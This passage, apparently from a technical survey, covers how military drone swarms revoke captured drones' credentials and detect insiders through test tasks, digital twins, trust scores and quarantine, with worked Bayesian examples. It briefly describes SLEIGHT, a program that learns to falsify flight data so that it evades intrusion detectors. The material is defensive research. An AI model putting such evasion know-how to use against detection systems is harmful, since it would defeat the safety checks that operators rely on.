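A drone's signatures remain valid after it is captured, so the command system has to revoke its credentials, and every partner has to learn of the revocation. Lassfolk and Kari suggest certificates with limited lifetimes or a blacklist, but leave the mechanism to future research. A third option is group re-keying, in which the remaining members switch to a new shared key that the captured drone does not receive.

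How long a partner goes on accepting the captured drone depends on which comes first, the news or the expiry date. If the command system takes time *d* to discover the capture, the news takes *r* to reach the partner, and the certificate has *e* left to run at the moment of capture, the partner accepts the drone for

min(*d* + *r*, *e*).

Suppose the enemy captures a drone at noon and can use its keys immediately. The command system detects the capture at 12:20. Partner X is in radio contact and learns of it at 12:21, while partner Y lost contact at noon and regains it at 15:00. In the cases with one-hour certificates, every drone last renewed its certificate at 11:40. In the other cases, the certificates have 30 days left.

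| Method | X accepts the captured drone for | Y accepts it for | What happens to Y, which is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revocation | 30 days | 30 days | Partners go on accepting it |
| One-hour certificates | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | Partners reject it from 12:40 |
| Revocation list | 21 minutes | 3 hours | Partners go on accepting it |
| Group re-keying | 21 minutes | 3 hours | It cannot talk to the re-keyed group from 12:21 |
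| Revocation list and one-hour certificates | 21 minutes | 40 minutes | Partners reject it from 12:40 |

**Short-lived certificates** are the only method here that works without a message reaching Y. The 40 minutes depends partly on when the captured drone happened to last renew its certificate. If it had renewed at 12:19, a minute before the discovery, its partners would have accepted it until 13:19. The longest possible exposure is the time to discovery plus one full certificate lifetime.

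Short certificate lifetimes also exclude sound drones that cannot renew. Y has no link to the authority, so other Estonian and Finnish drones reject it from 12:40 even if it is in range of them. Four-hour certificates would have kept Y in the swarm, but a captured drone could then have been accepted for up to four hours and twenty minutes. A commander who expects jamming should choose a longer lifetime if losing cut-off drones would do more harm than accepting a captured one for a few more hours. Loading each drone with a day's supply of one-hour certificates before take-off would also keep sound drones in the swarm, but an enemy who captures a drone gets its whole supply, so the exposure is no shorter than with a single one-day certificate.

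**Revocation lists** act faster for drones in contact and do not exclude those out of contact. But if Y has not received the new list when it meets the captured drone at 13:00, it has no reason to doubt the certificate. Any partner that has the signed list could pass it on, so Y might learn of the capture from X long before it hears from headquarters. An enemy will try to prevent that by jamming, or by meeting Y where there are no other drones. Y could also refuse all partners whenever its latest list is more than an hour old. That would stop it from relying on an outdated list, but the effect would be much the same as if all its partners' certificates had expired.

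Sending lists also uses radio time and battery power, and Lassfolk and Kari point out that frequent updates work against the radio silence their scheme is meant to allow.

**Group re-keying** suits swarms that share one key. Aydin (2022), in *Authentication and Handover Challenges and Methods for Drone Swarms*, proposed a way to share such a key with newcomers. If a drone is captured, the swarm must replace the key, and sending the new one to each remaining drone separately is a lot of work in a large group. Messaging Layer Security, an internet standard designed for group chats, reduces this work by arranging the members' keys in a tree. In a full tree of 64 drones, removing one takes between 5 and 10 encrypted copies of new key material, instead of 62. Rochford, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Securely Scaling Autonomy*, tested open-source software for this standard as part of a benchmark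 of seven cryptographic libraries. They judged group keying workable at swarm size, although one library scaled poorly.

Y missed the re-keying, so from 12:21 it can no longer read the group's messages, but it still shares the old key with the captured drone. If the swarm has no other means of authentication, Y can accept messages only from the enemy and from any other drones that missed the change. A time limit on the old key would cut off the captured drone, but it would also leave Y unable to communicate with any other drone. When Y returns, it must either apply each missed key change in order or rejoin the group.

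Individual keys limit the damage further. With a shared key, one captured drone lets the enemy imitate any member. If every drone has its own key, capturing 3 of 30 drones does not let the enemy imitate the other 27. *Toward Blockchain-Assisted Zero-Trust Secure Communication for Decentralized UAV Swarms in GPS-Denied Environments* therefore recommends individual keys, with revocations recorded in a ledger that the drones keep jointly and update by vote. The vote is reliable only if fewer than a third of the voting drones are Byzantine (faulty or malicious). In a standard vote, ten drones exchange about 180 messages to agree on one entry. The preprint calculates, but does not measure, that a swarm sending 100 messages a second would cut this traffic a hundredfold by recording only the 1% of messages that affect trust.

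A ledger makes it hard to falsify a revocation later, but it does not deliver the revocation to Y. It may even delay the decision to revoke, since seven of the ten drones must be in contact to agree. If jamming splits them into two groups of five, neither group can revoke anything.

### Who may revoke

Lassfolk and Kari thought that deciding who may blacklist a drone was harder than checking the blacklist. In a coalition, Finland would presumably want the final say over Finnish drones, but an Estonian commander may see one misbehave and have no link to Helsinki. If any member could revoke any other, an insider could expel uncompromised drones. The commander could also tell his drones to distrust the Finnish certificate authority. That would exclude every Finnish drone, which is excessive if the enemy has captured one relay but necessary if he has stolen the authority's signing key and can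 issue his own certificates.

Threshold signatures, which Rochford and colleagues also tested, offer a compromise. Such a signature is valid only if a set number of members cooperate, for example four out of ten. Four drones could then expel a fifth without contacting headquarters, and three captured drones could not forge an expulsion. Three sound drones could not expel a suspect drone either, but they could still ignore it.

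A captured drone could also destroy its own keys. AI Analytics' *Swarm SDK key management*, a vendor's account of its own product, claims that a captured device can wipe the relevant memory in 180 milliseconds. If that works, Y does not need to be told about the capture, because the enemy has no keys to sign with. But the drone must first detect the capture, which is more likely when somebody opens its case than when somebody takes over its software by radio.

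### Valid credentials and bad reports

Even perfect revocation starts only when somebody suspects a drone. Until then, an insider can sign false messages with a genuine key. *Toward Blockchain-Assisted Zero-Trust Secure Communication for Decentralized UAV Swarms in GPS-Denied Environments* therefore proposes checking each command separately from its sender. The receiving drone refuses an order that would take it outside its permitted area, or that arrives when its battery is low or its position uncertain. This stops some harmful orders, but an order to search the wrong valley would pass. The preprint allows a looser rule for emergency landings, because refusing a genuine landing order could be worse than obeying a false order to manoeuvre. An insider could use that exception to force working drones to land.

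A certificate may list a thermal camera among the Finnish drone's properties, but the lens may have cracked since the authority signed the certificate in the depot. Attestation does not cover the lens or the input the software receives. An approved program for recognising tanks has the same fingerprint whether the camera is pointed at a tank or an inflatable decoy.

Intentions are even harder to verify, since allies don't share every interest. Finland's signature would show that Finland vouches for the drone, and an attestation would show that the drone started with software Finland had approved. If that software kept the best pictures for Finnish commanders, the drone would still pass both checks. To detect this, the Estonian swarm would have to keep comparing the drone's reports with what its own drones saw, because an insider can behave well for a time, as Wang and colleagues warn.

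## Testing a drone by its behaviour

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues at Xi'an Jiaotong University in China proposed a way to detect insiders by their behaviour. A swarm manager, the software that assigns tasks, slips small test tasks in among the real ones and records how well each drone performs them. This is a form of behavioural authentication, which means repeatedly judging whether a member is genuine by how it behaves after joining. A group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic instead compares each drone with a simulated copy. The evidence for both methods comes from simulations and worked examples.

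### How the test tasks work

For a drone that has joined with valid credentials, the procedure runs like this:

1. The manager gives the drone a mixture of real tasks and test tasks. A typical test task is to fly quickly to a given point. The mixing is important, because an insider that recognised a test could behave well until it was over.

2. The manager measures the drone's delay and its accuracy, meaning the distance between the target and the point the drone actually reached.

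3. From these measurements, the manager updates the probability that the drone is an insider, using Bayes' rule.

4. The manager compares the result with preset thresholds to decide whether to admit the drone, reject it or refer it to its neighbours, which pool their own experience of it.

5. The manager repeats the process periodically, so a drone that the enemy captures in mid-mission can still fail.

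Accuracy is hard to measure. If the manager takes the arrival point from the drone's own report, an insider can falsely claim to have arrived. Keshavarz, Shamsoshoara and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time Framework for Trust Monitoring in a Network of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, suggest judging a survey flight by whether its pictures cover the whole area. Wang and colleagues also mention a method by Piana and colleagues, in which a verifier orders a drone to a position and checks whether its radio signal has the strength expected there.

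### What a failed test is worth

Bayes' rule combines the test result with how common compromised drones were to begin with. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the drone is compromised. Let *s* be the probability that a compromised drone fails the test, and *f* the probability that a sound one does. After a failure, the probability that the drone is compromised is

π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

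Suppose that one drone in 50 is compromised, and the test catches 90% of compromised drones and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. In a fleet of 1,000 drones, 18 of the 20 compromised ones fail, and so do 49 of the 980 sound ones. A drone that fails therefore has only a 27% chance of being compromised. If the manager tests those 67 drones again, and the second result does not depend on the first, about 16 compromised drones and two or three sound ones fail twice. A drone that fails twice therefore has an 87% chance of being compromised.

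The estimate also depends heavily on the starting figure:

| Results so far | If 1 drone in 50 is compromised | If 1 drone in 5 is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 2% | 20% |
| One pass | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| One failure | 27% | 82% |
| One failure and one pass | 3.7% | 32% |
| Two failures | 87% | 99% |

Wang and colleagues do not give values for their thresholds. Suppose the manager admits a drone if the probability that it is compromised is below 1% and rejects it if that probability is above 80%. If one drone in 50 is compromised, the manager admits a drone after one pass and refers it after one failure. If one in five is compromised, the manager rejects a drone after one failure but needs two passes to admit it. The manager therefore needs a decent estimate of the share of compromised drones before testing begins. That estimate has to come from intelligence, such as a report that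 the enemy tampered with one batch.

The referral option saves many sound drones. In the fleet of 1,000, a manager that rejected every drone after one failure would lose 49 sound drones to remove 18 compromised ones. The losses would grow with each round of tests, because a sound drone with a 5% failure rate has about an even chance of failing at least once in 14 independent tests. A manager that uses Bayes' rule avoids this by counting passes as well as failures.

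The 90% and 5% are invented, and the nearest measured rates are for faults rather than insiders. In 2025, Tan et al. tested RADD, a fault detector that combines 44 rules about drone missions with five machine-learning models, on simulated drones. RADD detected 93.84% of anomalies across six types of fault, with a false-positive rate of 2.33%. If a test for insiders did as well on each drone, and one drone in 50 were compromised, a drone that failed the test once would have a 45% chance of being compromised. That is probably optimistic, because an enemy can design an insider to look normal, which makes it harder to detect than a fault.

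### When two failures have one cause

The 87% figure holds only if the two failures are independent, and often they are not. A headwind that makes a sound drone late at 10:00 will probably make it late again at 10:05. A bent propeller slows the drone in every test until somebody replaces it. A jammer near the test area can push the drone off course in both tests.

Suppose that a sound drone that has failed once fails again with probability *c*, while a compromised one still fails 90% of the time. The second failure then multiplies the odds of compromise by 0.9/*c*. With one drone in 50 compromised, the results are:

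| Chance that a sound drone fails again | Probability of compromise after two failures |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent tests) | 87% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 27% |

In the last row, the second test adds no information, because a sound drone is as likely to fail it as a compromised one. A manager that assumed the tests were independent would still calculate 87% and reject the drone.

Delay and accuracy in a single test can mislead if the manager treats them as independent evidence, because one gust of wind can affect both. Suppose that sound drones take 30 seconds on average to reach the target and insiders take 36, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds for both. An arrival at 36 seconds is then about seven times as probable for an insider as for a sound drone. If the drone also stops several metres from the target, the manager may count this as further evidence that it is an insider.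 If a gust caused both errors, however, the manager has counted the effect of the wind twice.

The manager can make tests more independent by changing the place, the direction of flight and the altitude. It can also compare drones that fly in the same weather. In a method by Keshavarz and colleagues, a ground station scores each drone on the tasks it has completed, its energy use and its distance from the expected path, then compares the score with those of nearby drones doing similar work. A drone is suspect if it alone is slow, but the likely cause is the wind if they all are. Keshavarz and colleagues simulated groups of three drones with one under attack, running each scenario 1,000 times and scoring the drones at intervals such as every four minutes. They report that the attacked drone's score stood out, and that the method can tell an attack from bad weather.

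The method assumes that the enemy attacks only one drone in a group at a time. If the enemy controls two drones in a group of three, the uncompromised one looks abnormal. Comparing a drone with its neighbours also does little to distinguish damage from hijacking, because a drone with a bent propeller stands out as clearly as a hijacked one. In the scoring formula, unusual energy use raises the score and deviation from the path lowers it. If forged GPS signals lead a drone off course and it burns extra energy as a result, the two effects could offset each other and leave it with a fairly ordinary score.

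Allowing for wind also makes some attacks harder to detect. Keshavarz and colleagues describe an earlier detector, whose developers tested it on 20 simulated hijackings and 50 safe flights. It caught every obvious hijacking but missed some unstable flights that resembled normal flights in wind.

### What the simulation measured

Wang and colleagues simulated a swarm of 500 drones, 20% of which were insiders that could report false positions and leak details of their partners' configurations. Between seconds 2 and 5, forged satellite signals pushed one drone at the edge of the swarm off course at about 12 metres per second. Between seconds 10 and 30, an attacker broke into one drone after another to reach the most valuable ones.

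The test tasks are one of three parts of a larger defence. The other two correct false positions and trace the attacker's route through the network. The study compared the whole defence with six alternatives:

| Attack | Alternative | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged satellite signals | All drones cooperate at maximum range all the time | Highest cost of the four strategies |
| Forged satellite signals | Effort rises in proportion to the deviation | Overreacts to sudden deviations |
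| Forged satellite signals | Each drone minimises its immediate cost | Cost rises once the attack starts |
| Break-in from drone to drone | Exhaustive logical search for attack routes | Cost grows exponentially with the length of the route |
| Break-in from drone to drone | A single language-model agent looks for routes | Cost swings up and down |
| Break-in from drone to drone | Immediate repair of every weakness | Sharp peaks in cost, because repairs interrupt service |

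The full defence had the lowest cost during the satellite attack and the lowest average cost during the break-in. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to the behavioural test, which they say kept insiders from interfering. The results do not establish that, because the study reports no run with the test switched off, and none of the six alternatives is another way of authenticating drones. The results section also gives no figure for how many insiders the test caught or how many sound drones it rejected, so the simulation doesn't show whether real rates would be close to 90% and 5%.

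### Would an insider save energy?

The test can work only if insiders perform worse than sound drones. Wang and colleagues expect this because an insider often saves energy for a later attack. It does so by flying more slowly, since a drone's energy use commonly rises with the square of its speed, or by stopping short of the target. A sound drone completes the task within a normal energy budget.

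Flying a test task slowly would save an enemy drone very little energy. Suppose a drone can fly for 30 minutes and the task takes 30 seconds, or about 1.7% of the battery. Under the square rule, flying 10% more slowly saves 19% of the task's energy, which is about 0.3% of the battery, or less than six seconds of flight. A sensible enemy would not risk his place in the swarm for that. A quadcopter might save nothing, because it uses a lot of power to stay in the air and a slower flight lasts longer.

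More frequent tests would make good behaviour take more of the insider's time. If test tasks took up a fifth of the flight, the same trick would save the insider more than a minute. But the sound drones would also spend a fifth of their flight on tests.

Uncompromised drones may also have reasons to save energy, such as an ageing battery or a long way home. Keshavarz and colleagues think a hijacked drone may use less or more energy than normal, depending on what the attacker makes it do.

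A better argument for test tasks is that many hijackings noticeably change how a drone behaves. Remote control over a slow link delays its responses, and false position data sends it to the wrong place. According to Keshavarz and colleagues, a drone whose messages an attacker intercepts and alters usually skips some of its tasks. The test could catch such drones even if none of them were saving energy. It would be much less likely to catch a drone if the hijacker had left its flight software alone and altered only its reports.

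### The insider that waits

Wang and colleagues warn that insiders can behave well for a time, which fits badly with the assumption that they perform worse in tests. An insider that performs perfectly escapes detection and makes the manager more confident in it with each pass. With the invented error rates, three passes lower the estimated chance of compromise from 2% to about one in 42,000. But if all insiders fly as well as sound drones, the passes carry no information and the true chance is still 2%. If only half do, no number of passes can bring the true chance below about 1%. A clean record may also earn the insider a more important role, in which it can do more harm.

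*Stealthy Malicious Interference Detection in UAV Formations* (2026) treats the search for a hidden jammer as a game between two drones. The defending drone measures the quality of its radio link and updates the probability that a nearby drone is a jammer. The jammer can hide by interfering no more than an ordinary drone would, but then it also does no more harm than one. Test tasks don't give the defender this advantage, because an insider can fly perfectly to every test point and still send a false target position an hour later.

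When a test leaves doubt, Wang and colleagues rely on the neighbours' combined trust score, in which old good conduct gradually counts for less and a betrayal brings an extra penalty. This helps against an insider that misbehaves now and then, but it comes too late if the insider needs to act only once, for instance to send two bombers to the wrong coordinates. In that case, checking the coordinates against a second source protects the mission better than relying on the drone's record.

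Waiting to attack has drawbacks for the enemy. Until it attacks, the insider has to do useful work for the other side, and it may crash, be shot down or get new software first. These drawbacks are much smaller if the enemy only wants information. A drone that passes on everything it receives can fly normally for the whole mission, and neither its delay nor its accuracy reveals that it is spying.

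### Checking a drone against its simulated copy

*Trial by Twin* (Iqbal, Bangui and Rossi, 2025) compares a drone's behaviour with that of its digital twin, a simulated copy that runs on live data. The comparison is based on how this particular drone should behave in current conditions, so there is no need to guess how insiders behave. It also covers real tasks, so the drone does not have to use battery power on tests.

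Barbora Buhnova of Masaryk University sets out the basic exchange in *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (2022), using two drones that might collide:

1. Drone 1 asks Drone 2 for its twin, which is a declaration of how Drone 2 intends to behave.

2. Drone 1 checks the twin for harmful actions.

3. If it finds none, it runs the twin during the encounter and compares the prediction with what Drone 2 actually does.

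4. If Drone 2 departs from the prediction, Drone 1 can report it to a governing authority. The authority can lower Drone 2's reputation, watch it more closely or restrict what it does.

In *Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation*, Iqbal, Buhnova and Cioroaica (2023) propose building such a twin as a chart of 23 states, such as braking, turning or keeping a distance, with rules for moving between them. One safety rule keeps the drones at least 40 metres apart. If a drone departs from its declared behaviour, its partner avoids it, slows down or stops. The paper illustrates the idea with two delivery drones and reports no error rates.

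The 2025 version adds machine learning. According to Lasaris' *Trust Management between Systems*, a summary by the group behind the method, the twin uses data from AirSim, a flight simulator, including the health of the drone's sensors and its centrality, roughly its importance to the swarm's communications. The drones share their predicted and actual behaviour. Statistical models estimate how well each drone is coordinating with the others and classify it as trusted or malicious, and the process repeats. Iqbal, Bangui and Rossi tested this on a simulated delivery system under several kinds of attack. The summary reports which models were useful but not how often they were wrong. If the twin and the tested drones came from the same simulator, the test was easier than the real task, because a real drone never matches its model exactly.

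A good twin could handle wind better than test tasks do. If it receives the wind speed, it predicts that the drone will arrive late, so the manager doesn't suspect the drone when it does. A twin could also expose a waiting insider sooner. A drone that leaves its route at 20 metres per second is 40 metres from its predicted position within two seconds, but a manager that relies on test tasks might not notice until the next test.

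However, an insider that supplies its own twin can declare loose limits, or leave out the planned attack and behave as declared until the attack begins. The check for harmful actions in step 2 will not find an attack that the twin omits. A national authority could sign an approved twin for each type of drone, as it signs certificates, so that an insider could not substitute its own. *TRIBES*, a framework from researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology and two other universities, combines anomaly detection by digital twin with attestation, which would at least tie the prediction to known software.

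A twin also cannot predict what a camera should see in an unfamiliar valley, so a drone can report a tank that does not exist while its movements still match the twin's. Lasaris lists hidden malicious intentions among the field's open problems and says that attempts to detect them are likely to produce mistakes.

### What a combat unit may lack

A unit first needs an accurate model, or digital twin, of every drone. Iqbal and Buhnova's *Digital Twin Design for Autonomous Drones* found that even in civilian work, twins often lack a precise specification. At the front, mechanics fit different batteries, payloads and propellers, and each change alters how the drone flies. An ally may also refuse to share a model that reveals its drone's limits. If the model is out of date, a repaired drone looks hostile, and widening the permitted error to prevent this also lets an insider deviate further without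 being detected.

The comparison also requires fresh data over a working radio link. Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026), in *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms*, list jamming, forged signals, lost communications and compromised software among the conditions a swarm has to survive. Their design does not depend on constant contact, because each vehicle follows local rules between messages. Each observation also carries an expiry time, after which the system no longer uses it. A twin check also needs to account for the age of its data. At 20 metres per second, a drone travels 100 metres in five seconds, so a partner that compared a five-second-old position report with the present prediction would wrongly flag a sound drone. With time stamps, the partner could compare the report with the prediction for the moment when the drone sent it, but it would still detect misbehaviour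 five seconds late.

Forged satellite signals make a drone's position particularly hard to check. The drone calculates its position wrongly and reports that it is on course, so its reports match its digital twin even as it drifts away. A partner has to measure the drone's position by camera, radar or radio ranging to detect the drift, and small drones may not carry the equipment.

Running the twins also takes computing power. If each of 25 drones checks all the others, the swarm has to run 600 twins at once. A central computer would need only 25, but it needs a link to every drone, and losing the computer would end the checks for the whole swarm.

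A unit without good models could send two drones of the same type on the same task and compare their behaviour. Both fly in the same weather, and the comparison needs no simulation. However, this uses two drones for one job, and if they behave differently, the unit still has to find out which one is wrong.

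## Reputation scores and quarantine in a drone swarm

Drones that work together can observe much of one another's behavior without special tests. Each drone can check whether another relays its messages, arrives where it reported it would, and detects the same vehicles as other drones over the same road. A trust score summarizes one drone's observations of another as a number, and a reputation combines evidence from several observers. If a drone's score falls too low, the others can quarantine it by ignoring its messages or limiting its tasks.

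*SHIELD* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) combines trust between drones with quarantine, automatic recovery and occasional questions to a human operator. The team, which includes researchers from Virginia Tech and the US Army Research Laboratory, presented the system in August 2026 at a USENIX symposium on vehicle security. Like most experiments with trust scores for drones, theirs ran in simulation.

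### Turning observations into a score

Suppose that a partner behaves well in each act with a fixed but unknown probability θ, and that before the first observation every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *r* good acts and *s* bad ones, Bayes' rule makes each value likely in proportion to θʳ(1 − θ)ˢ. The trust score is the average of θ under this distribution, which is also the probability that the next act will be good. With both integrals running from 0 to 1,

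trust = ∫ θʳ⁺¹(1 − θ)ˢ dθ / ∫ θʳ(1 − θ)ˢ dθ = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

The result is the same as if the observer had started its count with one good act and one bad act. A newcomer therefore begins at 0.5, and a single good act raises its score to 0.67 instead of 1. After 40 good acts and 2 bad ones, the score is 41/44, or 0.93.

Statisticians call this distribution of θ a Beta distribution, and several designs for drones use it. Bhatt, Penumatsa and Kumar (2025), in *Hybrid MAC Protocol with Integrated Multi-Layered Security for Resource-Constrained UAV Swarm Communications*, divide the good count by the total, which gives the same score if both counts start at 1. Their swarm also chooses leaders using a weighted sum of each candidate's trust score, remaining battery and number of neighbours it can reach by radio. Each leader sets the radio timetable for its part of the swarm, so an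 insider that behaves well for long enough could gain control over when its partners transmit.

A camera drone is harder to judge than a relay, which either passes a message on or does not. In *Trusted Data Fusion, Multi-Agent Autonomy, Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton (2025) has each aircraft compare the data that nearby aircraft share, then update a Beta distribution for every partner and every tracked object. Data from trusted partners then count for more when the data are combined. In tests on simulated aerial scenes, Hallyburton reports better surveillance and an ability to detect malicious members. The comparison requires several aircraft to watch the same place, which leaves fewer to watch other places.

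### What forgetting gains and loses

A long good record delays the quarantine of a drone that the enemy has just captured. If a drone with 40 good acts and 2 bad ones commits 10 more bad acts in a row, its score is still 41/54, or 0.76. With a quarantine threshold of 0.7, its partners would keep trusting it until the fifteenth bad act in a row.

Gradually forgetting old evidence shortens that delay. Before adding each new observation, the observer multiplies both counts by 0.9, so evidence loses half its weight in just under seven observations. After the 10 bad acts, the 40 good ones count as 13.9 and the 12 bad ones as 7.2, and the score is 0.65.

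| Record so far | Score without forgetting | Score with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 40 good, 2 bad | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Then 10 bad | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Then 10 good | 0.80 | 0.78 |

With forgetting, the partners quarantine the drone at the ninth bad act instead of the fifteenth. But if it then behaves well, its score is back above 0.7 after four good acts. This quick recovery helps a drone that has flown out of a jammed area, but it also lets an insider regain trust and misbehave again.

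The example gives the first 42 acts their full weight and starts forgetting only afterwards. If the observer had forgotten at the same rate from the start, its evidence about a partner could never have weighed more than ten acts, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 10. The highest possible score would then be 11/12, or 0.92, and three bad acts in a row would bring it below 0.7. A few seconds of radio interference could lower a healthy drone's score that far. With a factor of 0.98, the evidence can weigh as much as 50 acts, and quarantine takes 18 bad acts in a row. A commander who expects heavy jamming and few captures should choose the longer memory.

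Bhatt and colleagues give evidence less weight as it ages, because the enemy may capture a good drone and mechanics may repair a faulty one. Their formula shrinks both counts in the same proportion, so a period without new observations leaves the score unchanged but makes the next observation count for more. In the formula with the added 1 and 2, such a period moves every score towards 0.5.

If partners ignore a quarantined drone completely, they collect no new evidence about it, and its score never rises back above 0.7. A sound drone can return only if its partners keep checking its messages without acting on them, or give it test tasks.

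### How SHIELD treats missing evidence

A score of 0.5 can belong to a newcomer or to a drone that has behaved well 20 times and badly 20 times. A commander might give the newcomer a trial and keep the other drone away from anything important. SHIELD tracks the difference with a quantity called evidential vacuity, which measures how little evidence an estimate rests on. In the usual formula, if there are *K* possible answers and the evidence is worth *E* observations,

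vacuity = *K* / (*E* + *K*).

The question of whether a partner behaves well has two possible answers, so a newcomer has a vacuity of 1 and a drone with 40 observations has a vacuity of 0.05.

Wasif and colleagues derive vacuity from how a drone's software interprets its sensor data. The software uses a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two answers. Suppose a camera drone must decide whether it sees a tank, a lorry or empty ground. In clear air, it might collect nine units of evidence for each answer, perhaps because the object has features of both vehicles and a camouflage net covers half of it. In thick smoke, it might collect one unit for each. An ordinary classifier would report 33% for every answer in both cases, but the vacuity is 0.1 in clear air and 0.5 in smoke. Looking again from another angle would help in the smoke, where the drone has little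 evidence. In clear air, it already has plenty, but the evidence conflicts.

In outline, SHIELD works as follows:

1. Each drone interprets its sensor data and estimates how much evidence it has.

2. The vacuity and the consistency of each partner's behaviour change the trust between drones. SHIELD keeps these values in a graph, a network in which the drones are points and the trust between two drones belongs to the line joining them.

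3. The swarm quarantines drones that it judges unreliable, so that their data stop influencing the others.

4. An intrusion response system contains the attack and tries to restore the affected drone without waiting for a person.

5. If a case remains ambiguous, the system asks the operator a question with two possible answers.

No central computer runs this loop, so losing one machine does not end the protection. Vacuity also affects intrusion detection and the decision to call the operator, so the designers don't need a separate measure of uncertainty for each.

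How well a drone can recover depends on what went wrong. One that followed forged satellite signals may only need to leave the area and find its true position. But malicious software may survive a restart, so a drone that looks healthy afterwards could still be under an attacker's control. It would be safer to give such a drone only harmless tasks at first.

The fifth step exists because, according to Wasif and colleagues, one person cannot effectively supervise more than about a dozen drones. The operator can answer a yes-or-no question quickly, but receives only the cases the software found hardest, perhaps after several quiet minutes, and may know little about what led up to them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in a similar position.

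Vacuity can also be a misleading guide to trust. When a sound drone in smoke correctly reports high vacuity because it has little evidence, its partners should give that report less weight, but they should not conclude that the drone is unreliable in general. An insider could send a false report with a vacuity close to zero. Partners could protect themselves by calculating the vacuity from the original images, but sending images takes far more radio capacity than sending a conclusion.

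### What happened in SHIELD's simulated missions

Wasif and colleagues simulated six classes of attack on swarms of 8 to 32 drones that monitored an area by flying between waypoints. The table lists typical symptoms of such attacks, but an uncompromised drone can also show any of them.

| Attack | What partners may notice | A harmless cause of the same thing |
|---|---|---|
| Forged GPS signals | The drone leaves its route | A strong crosswind |
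| Jamming | Its messages stop | Distance, or a failing radio |
| Byzantine manipulation | Its reports contradict the others | A dirty lens |
| Replay | Old messages arrive again | A relay that repeats a message after missing the acknowledgement |
| Malicious software | Its behaviour changes suddenly | A new task |
| Network intrusion | Unfamiliar commands appear | A second operator has taken over |

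SHIELD detected more than 80% of the compromised drones, with fewer than 15% false positives. Compared with the alternatives, it improved mission success by up to 60% and reduced human interventions by 53%. The 60% is the best case and a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 50% of missions to 80%, or from 10% to 16%. Wasif and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the system removed and found that the parts complemented one another. Performance declined gradually as the swarms grew.

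A false-positive rate near 15% would be high for a swarm with few insiders. Suppose that SHIELD catches exactly 80% of compromised drones and flags exactly 15% of sound ones, the limits of the reported range. In a swarm of 32, the average results would be:

| Compromised drones | Caught | Sound drones flagged | Share of flagged drones that are compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 26% |
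| 4 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 43% |
| 8 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 64% |

With four insiders, the swarm would quarantine about seven drones, more than half of them sound. The gain in mission success suggests that trusting compromised drones did more harm than quarantining a few sound ones. This trade-off may be good in a surveillance mission, where another drone can fly to a missed point, but it would be bad for a small group that depends on a single scout. At these error rates, quarantine is easier to defend than revoking credentials or destroying the drone.

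Other detectors have produced far fewer false alarms by limiting what they check. USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the programme of the same symposium, includes MIRAGE, a detector by Ka, Yeke and colleagues. It looks for cars that use valid credentials to broadcast false warnings of emergency braking. MIRAGE starts checking only when a car sends an emergency-braking warning, then compares the car's later movements with those of a car that has really braked. In simulation, it caught 88.3% of attacks, with 0.9% false positives. A swarm could likewise reserve its strictest checks for the messages that can do the most damage, such as new target coordinates.

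A skilled attacker may be harder to detect than the attacks in a fixed test set. At the symposium, Asif, Veksler and colleagues presented SLEIGHT, a program that learns to alter a drone's flight data just enough to push it off course without setting off the alarm. They tested it against four intrusion detectors, using real autopilot hardware and software connected to simulated flights. Against the two most advanced detectors, it avoided an alarm more than 90% of the time. It shifted landing points or routes by up to about 11 metres for a single drone and by more than 60 metres in swarms. SHIELD was not among the four, so the result doesn't show that SLEIGHT would defeat it. But a detection rate of 80% against known attacks is weak evidence of how well a detector would perform against an opponent who has practised against it.

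### How insiders abuse a reputation

A drone that has never worked with a partner can ask others about it. In a simple method, the drone multiplies the reported counts of good and bad acts by its trust score for the reporting drone, then adds the results to its own counts. Suppose drone A has seen drone D behave well four times and badly once, which gives D a score of 0.71. Drone B, which A trusts at 0.8, reports ten bad acts by D. A adds eight bad acts to its own record, and D's score falls to 0.33.

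If B is lying, one false accusation has put a sound drone into quarantine. If A had already seen 40 good acts and 2 bad ones from D, D's score would still be 0.79, so accusations do the most harm to newcomers. A could instead ignore accusations and wait until D misbehaved towards A itself, but if every drone did this, an insider could deceive each partner in turn. With forgetting at 0.9 and a threshold of 0.7, it could send two false messages to each of 31 partners that trusted it fully, 62 in all, before any of them quarantined it. Requiring accusations from two independent witnesses is a compromise, but an honest drone would then be ignored if it was the only witness, and two insiders could still make a false accusation together.

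Insiders can also praise one another. If B reports 20 good acts by a drone that A has never met, A's score for that drone rises from 0.5 to 0.94. To guard against this, A can count only its own observations when deciding whether to rely on a partner for anything important. However, a sound relay that has served half the swarm well for an hour must then earn the other half's trust from scratch. In both cases, witnesses should pass on only their own observations, because otherwise A may count one rumour repeated by three drones as three pieces of evidence.

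Weighting a drone's reports by its trust score has a further flaw, since a drone can relay every message perfectly and still lie about its partners. A separate score for honest reporting would help, but the swarm would have to check enough reports against the truth to build it, and it may not be able to do that during a mission.

A patient insider can avoid quarantine by mixing good and bad conduct. With forgetting at 0.9, it can misbehave in every fifth act indefinitely without its score dropping below 0.71. If each bad act counts three times, the same pattern brings the score down to 0.51 and the partners quarantine it. *IPEK* (2026), a trust scheme for networks of road vehicles, also treats good and bad evidence unequally. It caught more than 75% of attackers that chose when to misbehave, without revoking any honest vehicle in its test scenarios. But the harsher rule is dangerous wherever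 radio links are poor. A sound drone that loses every fifth message has the same record as the insider, so its partners quarantine it too.

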